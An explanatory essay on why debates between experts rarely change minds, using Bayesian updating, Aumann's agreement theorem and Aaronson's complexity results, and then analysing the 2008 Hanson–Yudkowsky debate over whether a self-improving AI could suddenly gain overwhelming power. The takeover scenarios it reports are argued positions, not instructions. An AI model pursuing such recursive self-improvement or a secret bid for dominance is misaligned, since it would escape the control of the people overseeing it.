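# Why debates between experts often fail to settle their disagreements, and how the scope and structure of the argument matter

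## What it would take for a debate to settle a disagreement

Experts debate in journals, on stage, and in long series of letters or blog posts. Most of these debates are adversarial, meaning that each party argues for a fixed side and tries to defeat the other's case. The better-supported view often fails to win the other side over. Informed and sincere people can exchange hundreds of pages and finish close to where they began, as the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky did in a debate on sudden AI takeoff that started in 2008. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a later check of their predictions, puts the debate's length at about 700 pages.

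Economists, computer scientists, psychologists and philosophers have offered explanations for why debates often fail to settle disagreements. Some blame how the parties argue, some blame how arguing affects the people doing it, and others think the opponents' starting assumptions are too different for argument to reconcile.

Whether a debate failed also depends on what people wanted from it. Settling a disagreement can mean that the debaters' views converge, that a third party such as a judge or reader reaches a sound verdict after hearing both sides, or that the debaters narrow the dispute and understand much better what they still disagree about. A criminal trial can succeed without bringing the prosecutor and defence counsel any closer to agreement, because its purpose is to produce a verdict. Two economists debating a minimum wage may keep their opposing forecasts but still narrow the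 dispute by discovering that it depends entirely on how fast firms replace workers with machines.

### Degrees of belief and the strength of an argument

Treating belief as a matter of degree makes it easier to say whether a debate changed anyone's beliefs, and by how much. Someone who gives a claim a 20% probability thinks it is four times as likely to be false as true, so their odds that it is true are 1 to 4. Updating means changing that degree of belief in response to an argument or evidence. The new odds should equal the old odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false.

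Suppose two engineers disagree about whether a bridge has a cracked bearing. Ruth puts the probability at 20% and Omar at 80%. An inspector then reports a grinding noise, which cracked bearings make 60% of the time and sound bearings 10% of the time. The likelihood ratio is therefore 6, so each engineer should multiply their odds of a crack by 6. Ruth's odds rise from 1:4 to 6:4, a probability of 60%, and Omar's rise from 4:1 to 24:1, about 96%. Both have updated correctly, but they still disagree. The gap between their probabilities has shrunk from 60 to 36 percentage points, while Omar's odds are still sixteen times Ruth's.

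An argument with a likelihood ratio near 1 should hardly change anyone's mind, however well its author puts it. Such arguments include points that a skilled advocate could have produced whether or not the claim was true, and points that the listener has already taken into account. Making many of these arguments helps little. Fifty arguments with a ratio of 1.02 each, even if they were wholly independent, would multiply the odds by about 2.7, less than half as much as the single grinding noise did.

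### The ideal case

The mathematician Robert Aumann proved in *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976) that if two perfect reasoners have the same prior probabilities, and their current probabilities for some event are common knowledge between them, then those current probabilities are equal. This holds even if they formed their opinions on quite different information.

The theorem rests on three strong assumptions. First, the two people must have a common prior, meaning that they would have assigned the same probability to everything before either learned any particular facts. Second, their current probabilities must be common knowledge, meaning that each knows the other's probability, each knows that the other knows this, and so on without end. Aumann remarked that people who tell each other their probabilities, and trust each other, make them common knowledge. Third, both must be ideally rational,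 drawing every inference their information supports and making no mistakes, and each must be able to count on the other to do the same.

Aumann called the result mathematically trivial once the framework is in place, and the proof is short. It starts with the set of situations that remain possible given everything the two people have in common knowledge. This set divides into the states of information that the first person might be in. Since her probability is common knowledge, it must be the same in all of those states, say 60%. The event's probability across the whole set is an average of its probabilities in those states, so it is also 60%. The same set can be divided by the second person's possible states of information. By the same reasoning, his probability equals the event's probability across the whole set, so it must be 60% too.

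An example from Aumann, with concrete labels added here, shows why two people can know each other's opinions and still disagree. A machine has a fault in one of four parts, each equally likely. The repair will be cheap if the fault is in part 1 or part 4. Anna runs a test that shows whether the fault is in parts 1–2 or parts 3–4. Ben runs one that shows only whether it is in part 4. Each knows which test the other ran, but not the result. The fault is in part 1. Anna learns that it is in part 1 or 2, so she gives a cheap repair a probability of 1/2. Ben learns that it is not in part 4, so he gives a cheap repair a probability of 1/3, because only one of the three remaining parts is cheap to repair.

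Anna can work out that Ben's number is 1/3, and Ben can work out that hers is 1/2, because it would be 1/2 whichever pair her test picked out. So each knows the other's opinion, and they still disagree. But Ben doesn't know that Anna knows his number. As far as he can tell, the fault may be in part 3. In that case, Anna would think it might be in part 4, and she couldn't tell whether Ben's number was 1/3 or 1.

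Talking closes the gap. The economists John Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (1982), in *We Can't Disagree Forever*, proved that two people with a common prior and a finite number of possible states of information will converge simply by announcing their probabilities in turn and revising them as they go. Anna and Ben need four announcements:

| Announcement | What the listener can infer | Anna | Ben |
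|---|---|---|---|
| Anna: 1/2 | Nothing, since either test result would give 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| Ben: 1/3 | The fault is not in part 4, which Anna knew already | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| Anna: 1/2 again | If her test had picked out parts 3–4, she would now be sure of part 3 and would say 0; so the fault is in part 1 or 2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Ben: 1/2 | They agree | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Anna never changed her answer, and an observer might have thought she was being stubborn when she said "1/2" a second time. But because she repeated it after hearing Ben's announcement, it gave him the information that changed his mind. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis showed in 1982 that, for any number of steps, they could construct a case in which two people repeat the same conflicting probabilities until the last step and then agree. *Rational Dialogues* (Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis, 2023) argues that any finite conversation, however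 crazy it sounds, is rational in some possible context. A transcript in which neither side changes position therefore does not by itself prove that either side reasons badly. This is still a poor excuse for most real stalemates, because long standoffs require specially constructed circumstances. In the 1982 model, one step is almost always enough to bring the two people to the probability they would have reached by pooling everything they knew.

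Two people's views can converge without bringing anyone closer to a sound verdict. Suppose that each tosses a fair coin in private and considers the claim that the coins match. Each gives the claim a probability of 1/2 whatever she sees, so they agree at once and learn nothing, though showing each other their coins would have decided the matter. A third party who relied on their agreement would learn nothing either. Cases like this are rare in the mathematics because they depend on exact ties. If both coins landed heads 51% of the time, a person who saw heads would announce 51% and a person who saw tails 49%. An ideal listener could infer the coin from that difference, but people who round their opinions to "about even" could not, so they have reason to exchange their grounds as well as their conclusions.

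Another of Aumann's examples shows how much a stated probability can leave out. Two people know nothing about the bias of a coin, and each has seen one toss, the first a head and the second a tail. Their probabilities for heads on the next toss are 2/3 and 1/3. When they announce these, each infers what the other saw and both move to 1/2. Suppose instead that each has seen four tosses, three heads and a tail for one and three tails and a head for the other, and neither knows how many the other saw. Their probabilities are again 2/3 and 1/3, but each may suspect that the other's rests on a single toss and give more weight to her own. Ideal reasoners would keep exchanging revised probabilities until they agreed. Tyler Cowen and Robin Hanson (who later debated Yudkowsky), in a passage reproduced on the economics website Econlib, described another person's opinion as a powerful summary of everything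 that person knows. The coin example supports this only for listeners who will do the arithmetic needed to infer the evidence behind the opinion.

### How much two ideal reasoners need to say

Eventual agreement would be of little use if it took a lifetime to reach. In *The Complexity of Agreement* (2005), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson asked how long the conversation has to be. He had conjectured that honest, rational people fail to agree because exchanging enough of what they know would take too long, but he proved this wrong.

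Aaronson uses an approximate standard of agreement. Two people estimating a quantity between 0 and 1, such as a probability, count as agreeing when their estimates are within ε of each other with probability at least 1 − δ under their shared prior. He proved that if they take turns announcing their estimates, they reach this standard after at most 1/(δε²) messages. They need at most 64 messages to come within 0.25 of each other with probability 0.75, and at most 1,000 to come within 0.1 with probability 0.9. This limit doesn't depend on how much the two people know or, as *Tractable Agreement Protocols* (2024) points out, on how complex their shared prior is.

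The reason is that each message sent during a disagreement raises a quantity that has an upper limit. This quantity is the larger of the two people's average squared estimates, where each average is taken over all the situations that the prior allows. As long as the two estimates remain more than ε apart with probability at least δ, each message raises it by more than δε². Estimates never exceed 1, so neither does this quantity, and the process must stop within 1/(δε²) messages.

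An exact number can carry unlimited information in its decimals, so Aaronson examined a version in which the parties say only whether their estimate is "high", "medium" or "low" compared with that of an imagined onlooker, who shares their prior and hears every message but has no private information. The number of messages still grows only in proportion to 1/(δε²). The constant in his proof, which he did not try to reduce, is 3,072. For the loose standard of agreeing to within 0.25 with a probability of three quarters, that gives about 197,000 messages of two bits each, or 49 kilobytes. This is roughly the size of eight thousand words of English text, and Hanson and Yudkowsky wrote many times that amount.

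Ideal conversation also feels quite unlike argument. Aaronson imagines that Bob puts the chance of useful quantum computers by 2050 at 5% and Alice puts it at 90%. Alice should expect her reply to move Bob to 90%, give or take the effect of whatever else he knows, rather than just to 10% or 15%, because her estimate already reflects what she heard from him and he can see that it does. In real arguments, people can nearly always predict that an opponent will still be far from their own estimate after the next reply, which is good evidence that the two of them do not meet the conditions of Aumann's theorem.

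Even perfect reasoners can need many more messages to agree under one procedure than under another. Aaronson constructed a case in which two parties who take turns stating plain estimates need nearly 1/ε² messages, because each message resolves one disagreement and creates the next. If each party instead sends a single batch of deliberately blurred information, they need two messages.

The guarantee in these results holds relative to the shared prior, so if that prior is badly wrong about the world, the two may agree on something false. A short conversation can also require a great deal of computation. Aaronson's method for using limited computing power to imitate ideal reasoners takes time that grows exponentially in 1/(δ³ε⁶), which is already 262,144 under the loose standard above. He called the method impractical. Two decades later, *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) still listed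 as open the questions of when people can reach agreement with a feasible amount of computation and when the estimate they agree on is approximately correct.

### A two-part diagnosis

If length is no obstacle in principle, then a long debate that leaves both parties' opinions unchanged must break at least one of the assumptions. The parties may lack a common prior. They may not report their opinions candidly, or may not believe each other's reports; Aaronson mentions people who defend a view for sport, as school debaters do. They may also process evidence badly. Aumann himself pointed to systematic biases in human judgement, and passed on the psychologist Amos Tversky's suggestion that people disregard information they find unpleasant. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) observes that disagreements over whether to go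 ahead with a project often persist even after the decision-makers have been thoroughly briefed and had a chance to deliberate together.

A written debate also differs from the procedure in the theorems in a simpler way. Ideal reasoners take turns stating a probability for the same fixed question. Each probability already reflects the speaker's weighing of everything she has heard, so an argument too weak to change it has no further effect on the conversation. Because the question is fixed, nobody can answer a challenge by changing the subject. Human debaters rarely state probabilities. They exchange arguments in whatever order and on whatever related topics they choose, and they weigh those arguments later or not at all.

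A short comment on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning, traces the trouble to these same two gaps. In a thread about the value of debate, some participants defended long debates for what readers get out of them, but the commenter focused on the debaters. When an exchange can run to 500 pages without either side significantly changing its view, the commenter argues, two things have gone wrong. The parties had no systematic way to determine "which arguments are strong and which ones are distractions". The scope of the debate, meaning the set of questions the parties may argue about, was also unrestricted, so each could "shift to more comfortable ground" when direct engagement became awkward.

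The comment offers no evidence, such as a count of subject changes in a transcript or a comparison of debates with and without a fixed scope. It is still a useful hypothesis because both halves make predictions that can be tested. If debaters cannot tell strong arguments from distractions, then much of what they write should concern points that either could lose without changing his mind, and a procedure that made them state how much each argument counts should shift their views. The procedure might not do so, because two opponents can each have a clear ranking of the arguments but rank them differently. Asking them to sort the arguments would then only show where they disagree, which would narrow the dispute without bringing their views together.

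If debates fail because debaters shift ground, the record of a failed debate should show one side responding to challenges by moving to a question on which its case was stronger, and debates with a narrower scope should change people's views more. But it is hard to tell whether a change of subject is evasive or relevant. The debater may be avoiding a strong argument, or may have seen that the real source of the disagreement lies elsewhere. In the latter case, a rule that held him to the original question would keep the two sides from ever finding that source. Telling these cases apart requires judging which arguments matter, so fixing the second failure depends partly on fixing the first.

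## The Hanson–Yudkowsky debate on sudden AI takeoff

Hanson and Yudkowsky had better prospects of agreeing than most opponents. They wrote for the same blog, Overcoming Bias, and both knew the theorems about ideal reasoners and thought them relevant to their dispute. From 12 November to mid-December 2008 they argued in a long series of posts, with guest contributions from Carl Shulman and James Miller. They debated in person in June 2011 at the trading firm Jane Street, and Hanson returned to the subject in later posts. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts, many of Hanson's and Yudkowsky's comments on them, a transcript of the live debate and some later material. It was published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky worked.

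Yudkowsky argued that an AI able to redesign itself would probably reach a point where each improvement made the next one easier. It could then go from unremarkable to far more capable than anything else in weeks or even hours. The jump would be local, happening inside one system rather than across a whole economy. He reasoned that the processes behind earlier improvements had hardly ever improved themselves. Evolution produced better animals, and scientists produced better tools, but the tools did not redesign the scientists' brains. An AI that understood its own code could redesign the system that was making the improvements.

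Hanson also expected an upheaval, but one that many people and firms would share. He reasoned from the history of economic growth, which had sped up sharply with the arrival of humans, then farming, then industry. Another such change might come within a century, and the world economy might then double every week to month. He thought the change would more likely come from emulations, which are computer copies of particular human brains, than from hand-coded AI. In his view, progress needs thousands of small innovations, and these leak to competitors, so any single project is unlikely to get very far ahead.

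On 18 November Hanson listed seven points on which he and Yudkowsky seemed to agree, including that machine intelligence would probably arrive within a century and that some people should already be working on making it friendly. They disagreed most about the chance that a single hand-coded AI would go suddenly, and without warning, from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. Hanson put it below 1% and thought Yudkowsky put it above 10%. Yudkowsky did not address the number in his printed reply. If Hanson was right about Yudkowsky's estimate, their odds differed by a factor of at least 11, so a single argument with a likelihood ratio of 11 could have moved Hanson from 1% to 10%.

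### Engelbart's tools

Hanson began by describing an imaginary firm called UberTool, which plans to improve a set of tools, use the better tools to improve them again, and keep the results to itself until it can dominate most industries. He asked what would persuade an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working. The next day he gave the real example of Douglas Engelbart, the inventor of the computer mouse, who saw in 1962 that people could use computers to build better computer tools. Engelbart's team demonstrated hypertext and video conferencing in 1968, but it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and never came close to dominating anything. Hanson asked why the AI scenario was reasonable if UberTool's plan was not.

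Yudkowsky first answered by asking what distinguished Engelbart from the two earlier cases in which something really had taken over the world, the origin of life and the origin of human minds. These were the examples his theory handled best. The question was relevant because the two men disagreed about which past events an AI takeoff would resemble, though it also looks like he was changing the argument.

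Hanson had posted a list of factors that determine how far the leader in a technological race pulls ahead of its rivals, and Yudkowsky soon gave a more direct answer. He accepted every factor and suggested more, including "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output feeds back into its own improvement. He wrote that such factors explained why human brains took over and Engelbart's team didn't. Hanson added many of the suggestions to his list, but he wasn't sure he understood recursivity, and he didn't see why AIs should benefit more from their earlier successes than human teams with good tools. Within the first week, the two men had reached the idea that Yudkowsky's case depended on, and neither had evaded the other, but they still hadn't made themselves understood.

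### The quarrel over the key argument

On 18 November, Hanson asked Yudkowsky to reveal the analysis behind his view, and wrote that it was up to Yudkowsky to show how his own concepts led to a sudden, superpowerful AI. Yudkowsky began his next post with the Big Bang, because he thought it wise to check first whether they disagreed about the past, since such a disagreement might be easier to resolve.

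Hanson then summarized Yudkowsky's argument in three paragraphs and asked whether the summary was close enough to be worth answering. In his version, a machine can redesign itself more thoroughly than a brain can, so its intelligence should grow faster, and a system with a faster growth rate eventually wins whatever its starting point. Yudkowsky replied with a different argument. He would fit curves to the history of evolution and invention, then ask what happens to those curves when a system puts much of its output into improving itself. He argued that the resulting curve would be either flat or explosive. He admitted writing this in a hurry, and also said that Hanson was wrong to expect to know what Yudkowsky would say next.

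On 21 November Hanson wrote that they couldn't debate much more until Yudkowsky directly made his key argument, and proposed a pause until Yudkowsky was ready. Yudkowsky called this a clash of styles. He liked to go through the premises in order and resolve each disagreement before moving on, because people who start from a disputed conclusion tend to look for reasons to defend it. Hanson answered that when he attends a talk, he waits for the main point and then challenges only the claims that matter to it. He expected much of what Yudkowsky had written to turn out not to matter.

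This is the debate's strongest evidence for the first half of the LessWrong commenter's diagnosis, that the parties had no way to tell strong arguments from distractions. After more than a week of posts, Hanson still couldn't tell which of Yudkowsky's claims mattered most to his argument. Both men had thought about this problem, but their methods for dealing with it conflicted. Yudkowsky's has some merit, because a reader who hears the conclusion first may well judge the premises by whether he likes where they lead. But it also takes a lot of time, and a debate that proceeds this way may end before anyone reaches the main question.

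### Testing the theory against history

The two came closest to an empirical test in an exchange that began earlier, in June 2008. Yudkowsky had written that most innovations leave the process of innovation unchanged, but that a few "meta-level" changes, such as sex and science, alter it and start an era in which everything goes faster. Hanson inferred that, if so, the largest jumps in growth should coincide with the start of natural selection and of human culture, and the next largest with cells, sex, writing and science.

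Hanson thought the historical record didn't fit Yudkowsky's theory. Of five dramatic events in the fossil record, from the first cells 3.8 billion years ago to the first multicellular animals 0.6 billion years ago, perhaps two matched Yudkowsky's second rank of innovations and none matched his first rank. The arrival of humans, farming and industry had changed growth rates by similar amounts, although the theory seemed to imply that the arrival of humans had by far the strongest effect. Hanson also found it implausible that writing had caused farming, since few people could write and what they wrote didn't help farmers much.

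Yudkowsky answered at length on 21 November. He said it had never occurred to him to derive such predictions, and he praised Hanson for trying. But he said his theory described how quickly better designs appear, and he denied that growth measured this. For example, a new kind of wolf that uses 10% more energy and hunts 20% better may replace the old kind while the number of wolves falls, because the prey can't support as many. Hanson replied that if Yudkowsky couldn't connect his concepts to the historical record, he had better have some other data to connect them to. Yudkowsky said this depended on how exact the predictions were meant to be, since loose qualitative predictions need less support than exact ones.

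On the same day, Yudkowsky responded directly to Hanson's list of events, going through them one by one. He argued that cells and DNA had mattered mainly because they opened up new possibilities for evolution to explore, while sex had changed how evolution worked. Two of the other events seemed unimportant to him. He wrote that he had never held that an innovation's impact is proportional to how "meta" it is. Hanson accepted this and proposed they agree that impact depends on much more than that.

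This exchange counts against the second half of the diagnosis. Yudkowsky discussed Hanson's evidence in detail, and the two ended with a statement both could accept. But their agreement did little to settle the larger dispute, because it meant the fossil record could no longer test their theories. If Yudkowsky's theory allows ordinary innovations to have huge effects and meta-level ones to leave little trace in the fossils, then the fossil record is about as likely under his theory as under Hanson's. Yudkowsky's case then had to rest on what full self-redesign would do, and there was no historical example of that.

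### The question about architecture

On 3 December Yudkowsky partly specified what would count against his view by listing outcomes that should not happen if his analysis was right. One was an AI that improves itself from stupidity to the level of a very smart human and then stops. Another was an AI that its programmers push smoothly past human level without its ever gaining insight into its own workings or taking off. A third was the future he thought Hanson expected, in which many specialised AIs trade skills and knowledge and grow together as an economy.

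To argue against this third outcome, he had to discuss trade, which was Hanson's subject. He claimed that AIs with different designs would find it very hard to exchange what they had learned. Even two copies of the same program would form their own concepts and in effect think in different languages, so one AI's improvements would not spread to others. Hanson replied directly in a later post that new technologies nearly always begin in many forms and then converge on a few standards, and that AI developers would have commercial reasons to do the same.

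Four days after Yudkowsky's list, Hanson tried to identify the core of the disagreement. He distinguished an AI's architecture (its basic design) from its content (the many small pieces of knowledge and skill it accumulates). If content matters most and developers share it, the AI industry may grow very quickly without any one project leaving the others behind. Yudkowsky's scenario therefore required a rapid succession of powerful insights into architecture. Even twenty insights that each doubled a system's effectiveness would make the system only about a million times more effective, which Hanson thought was nowhere near enough. He asked what evidence there was for such a succession.

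People who study disagreement call a question like this a crux if its answer would change someone's view of the main claim. Yudkowsky's first reply, in the comments, didn't address it and instead discussed whether AIs would cooperate to cut humans out of the economy. In a post the next day, he said he had spent his daily walk asking himself how much of AI comes down to large insights and how much to unavoidable detail, but he didn't say what he had concluded. He proposed instead that they disagreed because Hanson filled his models with "little black boxes" that behaved like cheap humans, and never considered what would happen if someone opened the boxes and made the minds inside bigger, faster or better designed. He pointed out that neurons run at less than a millionth of the speed of transistors, and that a chimpanzee's brain has a quarter of the volume of a human's but four chimpanzees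 don't equal one human.

Hanson replied on 10 December in a post called "What Core Argument?". He quoted Yudkowsky's question about large insights, presented the passages about brains as the answer, and objected that they didn't answer it. A badly designed brain leaves room for improvement, but that doesn't show how much of the improvement would come from architecture, or how quickly anyone would find it. Yudkowsky responded that the question and the passages were unrelated, and that he had mentioned the question only because he was thinking about it that day.

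After three days, nobody had answered the question that Hanson considered decisive, and he had spent part of a post rebutting an answer that nobody had given. On 11 December Yudkowsky listed his positions without trying to justify them. One was that intelligence is mostly a matter of architecture, and architecture mostly a matter of deep insights. The debate had by then run for a month, but he said the blog had not yet addressed this point much.

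This episode fits both parts of the diagnosis, because Hanson had picked out the argument that mattered most to him and Yudkowsky had moved from it to the nature of minds, a subject he was more comfortable with. Hanson similarly tended to turn to economics. When Yudkowsky complained about the black boxes, Hanson replied that economists have many models of how products improve, and that an AI could count as a product made of "mind parts" that firms buy, sell and upgrade. He wrote that they had been debating exactly how easily firms could improve those parts. This fairly translates Yudkowsky's claim into economics, but it doesn't estimate how fast the parts would improve.

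Hanson also relied on the judgement of growth economists, who had tested their models over decades. Yudkowsky objected that all their experience concerned humans. The two then looked for a referee. Yudkowsky suggested James Miller, and Hanson suggested his colleague Garrett Jones, who specialised in intelligence and growth. After asking whether Jones had already heard Hanson's side, Yudkowsky agreed to read Jones's opinion by email. Their search for a referee suggests that they wanted to do more than stay on comfortable ground.

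### Three short arguments and a theory of stalemate

Yudkowsky came closest to stating his main arguments in *Disjunctions, Antipredictions, Etc*, a post of 9 December. He had been getting into the habit of considering several specific futures instead of betting on one, and he also tried to make his reasoning short enough to fit on a T-shirt. This produced three arguments, which Hanson and Yudkowsky reprint. First, he asked what happens when computers do the research, if computing power per dollar doubles every eighteen months. Second, he argued that human brains are so similar to chimpanzee brains, and so much more powerful, that modest improvements in design must bring large gains. Third, he argued that humans have only four times the brain volume of chimpanzees, whereas an AI might suddenly acquire a thousand times as much computing power.

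Yudkowsky added that these arguments were partly independent, so any one of them might be enough to produce a hard takeoff. If he was right, this was a good reason for confidence, because an outcome is more likely when it can happen in three ways than in only one. It also made his position hard to argue against, because refuting one argument would leave the other two, and he didn't say which he considered strongest or how far his estimate would fall without it. Hanson wrote the next day that he had yet to understand the argument from chimpanzee brains at all.

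Yudkowsky defended the claim about speed in the same post. He argued that some predictions sound bold only because people pay too much attention to a small part of the range of possibilities. A man who thinks he has an even chance of winning the lottery, because he will either win or not, would be startled to hear that he won't win. A takeoff within a week sounds startling in the same way. A 2 GHz processor core performs about 10¹⁵ sequential steps in a week and about 10¹⁹ in a century. These numbers are only four orders of magnitude apart, so a takeoff of unknown length would probably take either less than a week or more than a century. If it would take more than a century, some faster AI will overtake it first.

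Yudkowsky called this a naive version of the argument, and Hanson mocked it by comparing himself to the woman in a Monty Python sketch who agrees to give up her liver after hearing how vast the universe is. The serious objection behind the joke is that the conclusion depends on treating each order of magnitude as about equally likely, which is a strong assumption. If AI progress requires people to build hardware and run experiments, how long those take is better evidence than how many steps a processor can perform.

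On 10 December Yudkowsky turned to the stalemate itself in a post called "The Mechanics of Disagreement". Suppose that Clara has evidence favouring heads by 4 to 1 and announces a probability of 80%. David hears this and announces 25%, or odds of 1 to 3. If he counted her evidence in full, his own must favour tails by 12 to 1, and Clara should adopt his answer. But David may think that Clara overrates her evidence, and count it as only 2 to 1. In that case his own evidence favours tails by just 6 to 1. If Clara is sure that her evidence deserved its full weight, she should combine 4 to 1 for heads with 6 to 1 for tails, which gives 40%. (The post says 57% at this step, a figure its own ratios don't produce.)

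Two people can therefore share every argument and still disagree because each thinks the other trusts himself too much. Yudkowsky thought that attempts to resolve this trail off into "psychoanalysis and noise". He listed three excuses for continuing to disagree: the other person's arguments are clearly flawed, he clearly isn't taking yours into account, or he is clearly biased in his own favour. He noted that creationists use all three against scientists. Hanson replied that if you knew your opponent would hold out against you only when one of these things was clearly true of you, his holding out would be a reason for you to back down. Anyone who uses the excuses must therefore assume that his opponent doesn't apply them with the same care.

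Neither man then said how much he discounted the other's judgement. Yudkowsky had observed in November that, because their viewpoints differed, each found it more obvious that the other was wrong than that the other was rational. In terms of Aumann's theorem, they no longer trusted each other enough to treat the other's opinion as evidence.

The diagnosis leaves out that the two also misunderstood each other. When Yudkowsky described Hanson's expected future, he warned that he might be attacking a straw man and said that Hanson had done the same to him. When Hanson set out their contrasting visions on 9 December to try to find the core of the dispute, Yudkowsky replied that Hanson's account of his views was not even a poor one. Restricting the scope of the debate wouldn't have prevented these misunderstandings, and people can't rank arguments they have misunderstood.

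### How it ended

Both men stopped debating because they had had enough. Hanson wrote on 7 December that the discussion had already taken more time than he had planned. Yudkowsky wrote the next day that he too felt burned and doubted they would finish. By 10 December Hanson had concluded that there was "just not much there" at the core of Yudkowsky's argument. Nothing in these closing posts suggests that either had changed his mind about the chance of a sudden, local takeoff.

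They had narrowed the dispute, however, much of it in a few lines of comments. Hanson took Yudkowsky to be predicting that an AI's capability would grow by more than twenty orders of magnitude in about a week. Yudkowsky corrected him, saying he expected some years of work to reach a critical point, then growth of two to six orders of magnitude before the AI developed advanced nanotechnology, and more after that. On 11 December he added that his argument would survive even if the takeoff lasted two years. Hanson pointed out that if the AI became visible after one year, the rest of the world would have another year to destroy it. Yudkowsky replied that keeping a project secure for two years was difficult but hardly unheard of. Whether a project could be kept secure for that long was a more tractable question than the one they had started with.

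Their practical disagreement also proved smaller than it had seemed. In a comment on a 15 December post, Hanson said he approved of Yudkowsky's work on what to do with an all-powerful AI, and thought someone should be doing it even if the chance of needing it was rather small. He worried only that if too many people overestimated that chance, other important futures would get too little attention.

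### Scoring the predictions

About fifteen years after the debate began, the LessWrong writer who had put its length at about 700 pages went through it looking for predictions that events had since tested. The writer's criterion was how much more surprised a believer in one man's view would have been than a believer in the other's, which is a rough likelihood ratio. The clearest results were these:

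| Issue | Yudkowsky's view | Hanson's view | Closer to events, in the writer's judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyc, an attempt to build AI by entering millions of facts by hand | Hopeless | Promising | Yudkowsky |
| Whether AI or brain emulations would come first | AI | Emulations, by a small margin | Yudkowsky, though both had been very uncertain |
| Whether AIs could easily share what they had learned | No | Yes, as designs converged | Hanson |
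| Whether clever algorithms would matter far more than computing power | Yes | No | Hanson |

The writer concluded that Hanson had probably done a little better, although a reader who weighted the topics differently could call it a tie or a clear win for Hanson. The writer scored only incidental predictions about developments short of superintelligence, so the scoring did not cover the question the two had debated.

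Readers immediately disputed the scoring. One thought that Yudkowsky had obviously won on sharing, because developers mostly train each new system without reusing the old ones. Others replied that researchers can combine the abilities of two models by averaging their internal settings. Someone responded that this requires models with a common start to their training, which most large models don't have. On algorithms, one commenter thought that modern papers would have helped researchers in 2008 more than a shipment of modern chips. Another argued that the writer had been too kind to Hanson, whose admiration for Cyc suggested that he expected AI to need separate engineering for each skill.

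Since the debaters never agreed on what would count as "sharing" or as an "insight", each reader had to supply a definition. Another commenter remarked that if people still argue about whether a prediction came true after its time has passed, it may have been astrology all along. That is too harsh on the predictions about Cyc and emulations, which few people disputed, but it is a reasonable complaint about the other two, which bear more directly on whether a takeoff would be local.

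### Later debates and current views

Yudkowsky returned to the subject in late 2021 in a written dialogue with Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who expected AI progress to be fast but continuous, with large economic effects before any system could take over. The two had trouble finding near-term events that they would forecast differently. One they did find was whether an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Christiano gave this less than 8% and Yudkowsky more than 16%. In July 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind both announced gold-medal scores. The likelihood ratio in Yudkowsky's favour was therefore about 2, which would move an onlooker who had been evenly split between the two men to about 67% for Yudkowsky. This is a small update from a long dialogue, but the 2008 debate produced no comparable measurable result.

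In July 2024 Hanson debated Liron Shapira, a podcaster who broadly shares Yudkowsky's view. Hanson still put the chance of an AI catastrophe below 1%, while Shapira put it at roughly 50%. These estimates depend heavily on what counts as a catastrophe. In the discussion of the scored predictions, one reader recalled that Hanson had put the chance of human extinction within a year of human-level AI at about 30%. Another pointed out that Hanson might be satisfied with a future in which AIs peacefully replace humanity, which might appal Yudkowsky. In September 2025 Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares published a book arguing that if anyone builds a superintelligent AI with anything like present methods, everyone on Earth will die.

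## Ranking arguments by strength

Yudkowsky gave three short arguments for a fast takeoff without saying which was strongest, and Hanson spent about three weeks asking him for his key argument. Each could have ranked his arguments by giving every one a likelihood ratio (the factor by which it should multiply the odds) and starting with the largest. A debater who dislikes numbers can instead ask how much his own estimate would change if a given argument turned out to be worthless.

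When nobody ranks the arguments, readers tend to judge an argument's importance by how much space it gets, which can be badly misleading.

### Strength and independence

Suppose two historians dispute whether a letter attributed to a queen is a forgery. The first has one argument, that papermakers seem to have introduced the paper's watermark forty years after the queen died. Experts sometimes misdate watermarks, so this isn't conclusive, but say it has a likelihood ratio of 20 in favour of forgery. The second historian has ten small, independent arguments that the letter is genuine. For example, the ink is the right colour, the folds match the queen's habits, and a servant's accounts mention a messenger that week. Each of the ten has a likelihood ratio of 1.1.

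The ten small arguments multiply to about 2.6. Dividing 20 by 2.6 leaves about 7.7 to 1 in favor of forgery, so a reader who began with even odds should now put the probability of forgery at about 89%. But if every argument gets a paragraph of the same length, the watermark takes up only one eleventh of the text, and a reader who judges by the amount of text on each side will think the letter is genuine. An opponent who answers every paragraph will spend ten elevenths of her reply on arguments that together multiply to only 2.6.

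Multiplying the ratios is correct only if the arguments are independent, meaning that accepting one doesn't change how much the next should count. Suppose instead that all ten make the same point, that the letter sounds like the queen, using details such as her greeting, her favourite proverb and her habit of complaining about the weather. A forger who had studied her letters would get all of these right, so after the first argument the other nine add nothing. The ten are then worth 1.1 together, and the balance rises to about 18 to 1 for forgery. Most real arguments overlap only partly, so a reader can ask how much each one adds for someone who already accepts the earlier ones, and multiply those smaller ratios.

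Many weak arguments can still outweigh a strong one. If the second historian has twenty independent arguments with a ratio of 1.2 each, they multiply to about 38. This exceeds the watermark's 20, so a reader who began with even odds should now think the letter is about 66% likely to be genuine. A historian who discussed only the watermark, because it was the strongest argument, would reach the wrong conclusion. A useful ranking therefore has to account for both strength and independence.

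A case built from many small arguments is also easy to misjudge. If each of the twenty is really worth 1.15, their product is only about 16, and the watermark outweighs them. Few people could tell an argument worth 1.15 from one worth 1.2, and someone who slightly overrates one argument for his own side probably overrates the others too. The watermark would easily outweigh the ten arguments worth 1.1 each even if it were worth half as much as the first historian thinks.

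### A hundred reasons

Commenters on a post by the blogger Scott Alexander argued about how someone who holds a view for many small reasons can debate it in good faith. One described believing a claim for a hundred reasons that are sufficient only together. This commenter expected ten to be wrong and would stand by the claim as long as fifty were true. In an argument, the commenter would list ten reasons and, whenever someone refuted one, supply another from the remaining ninety.

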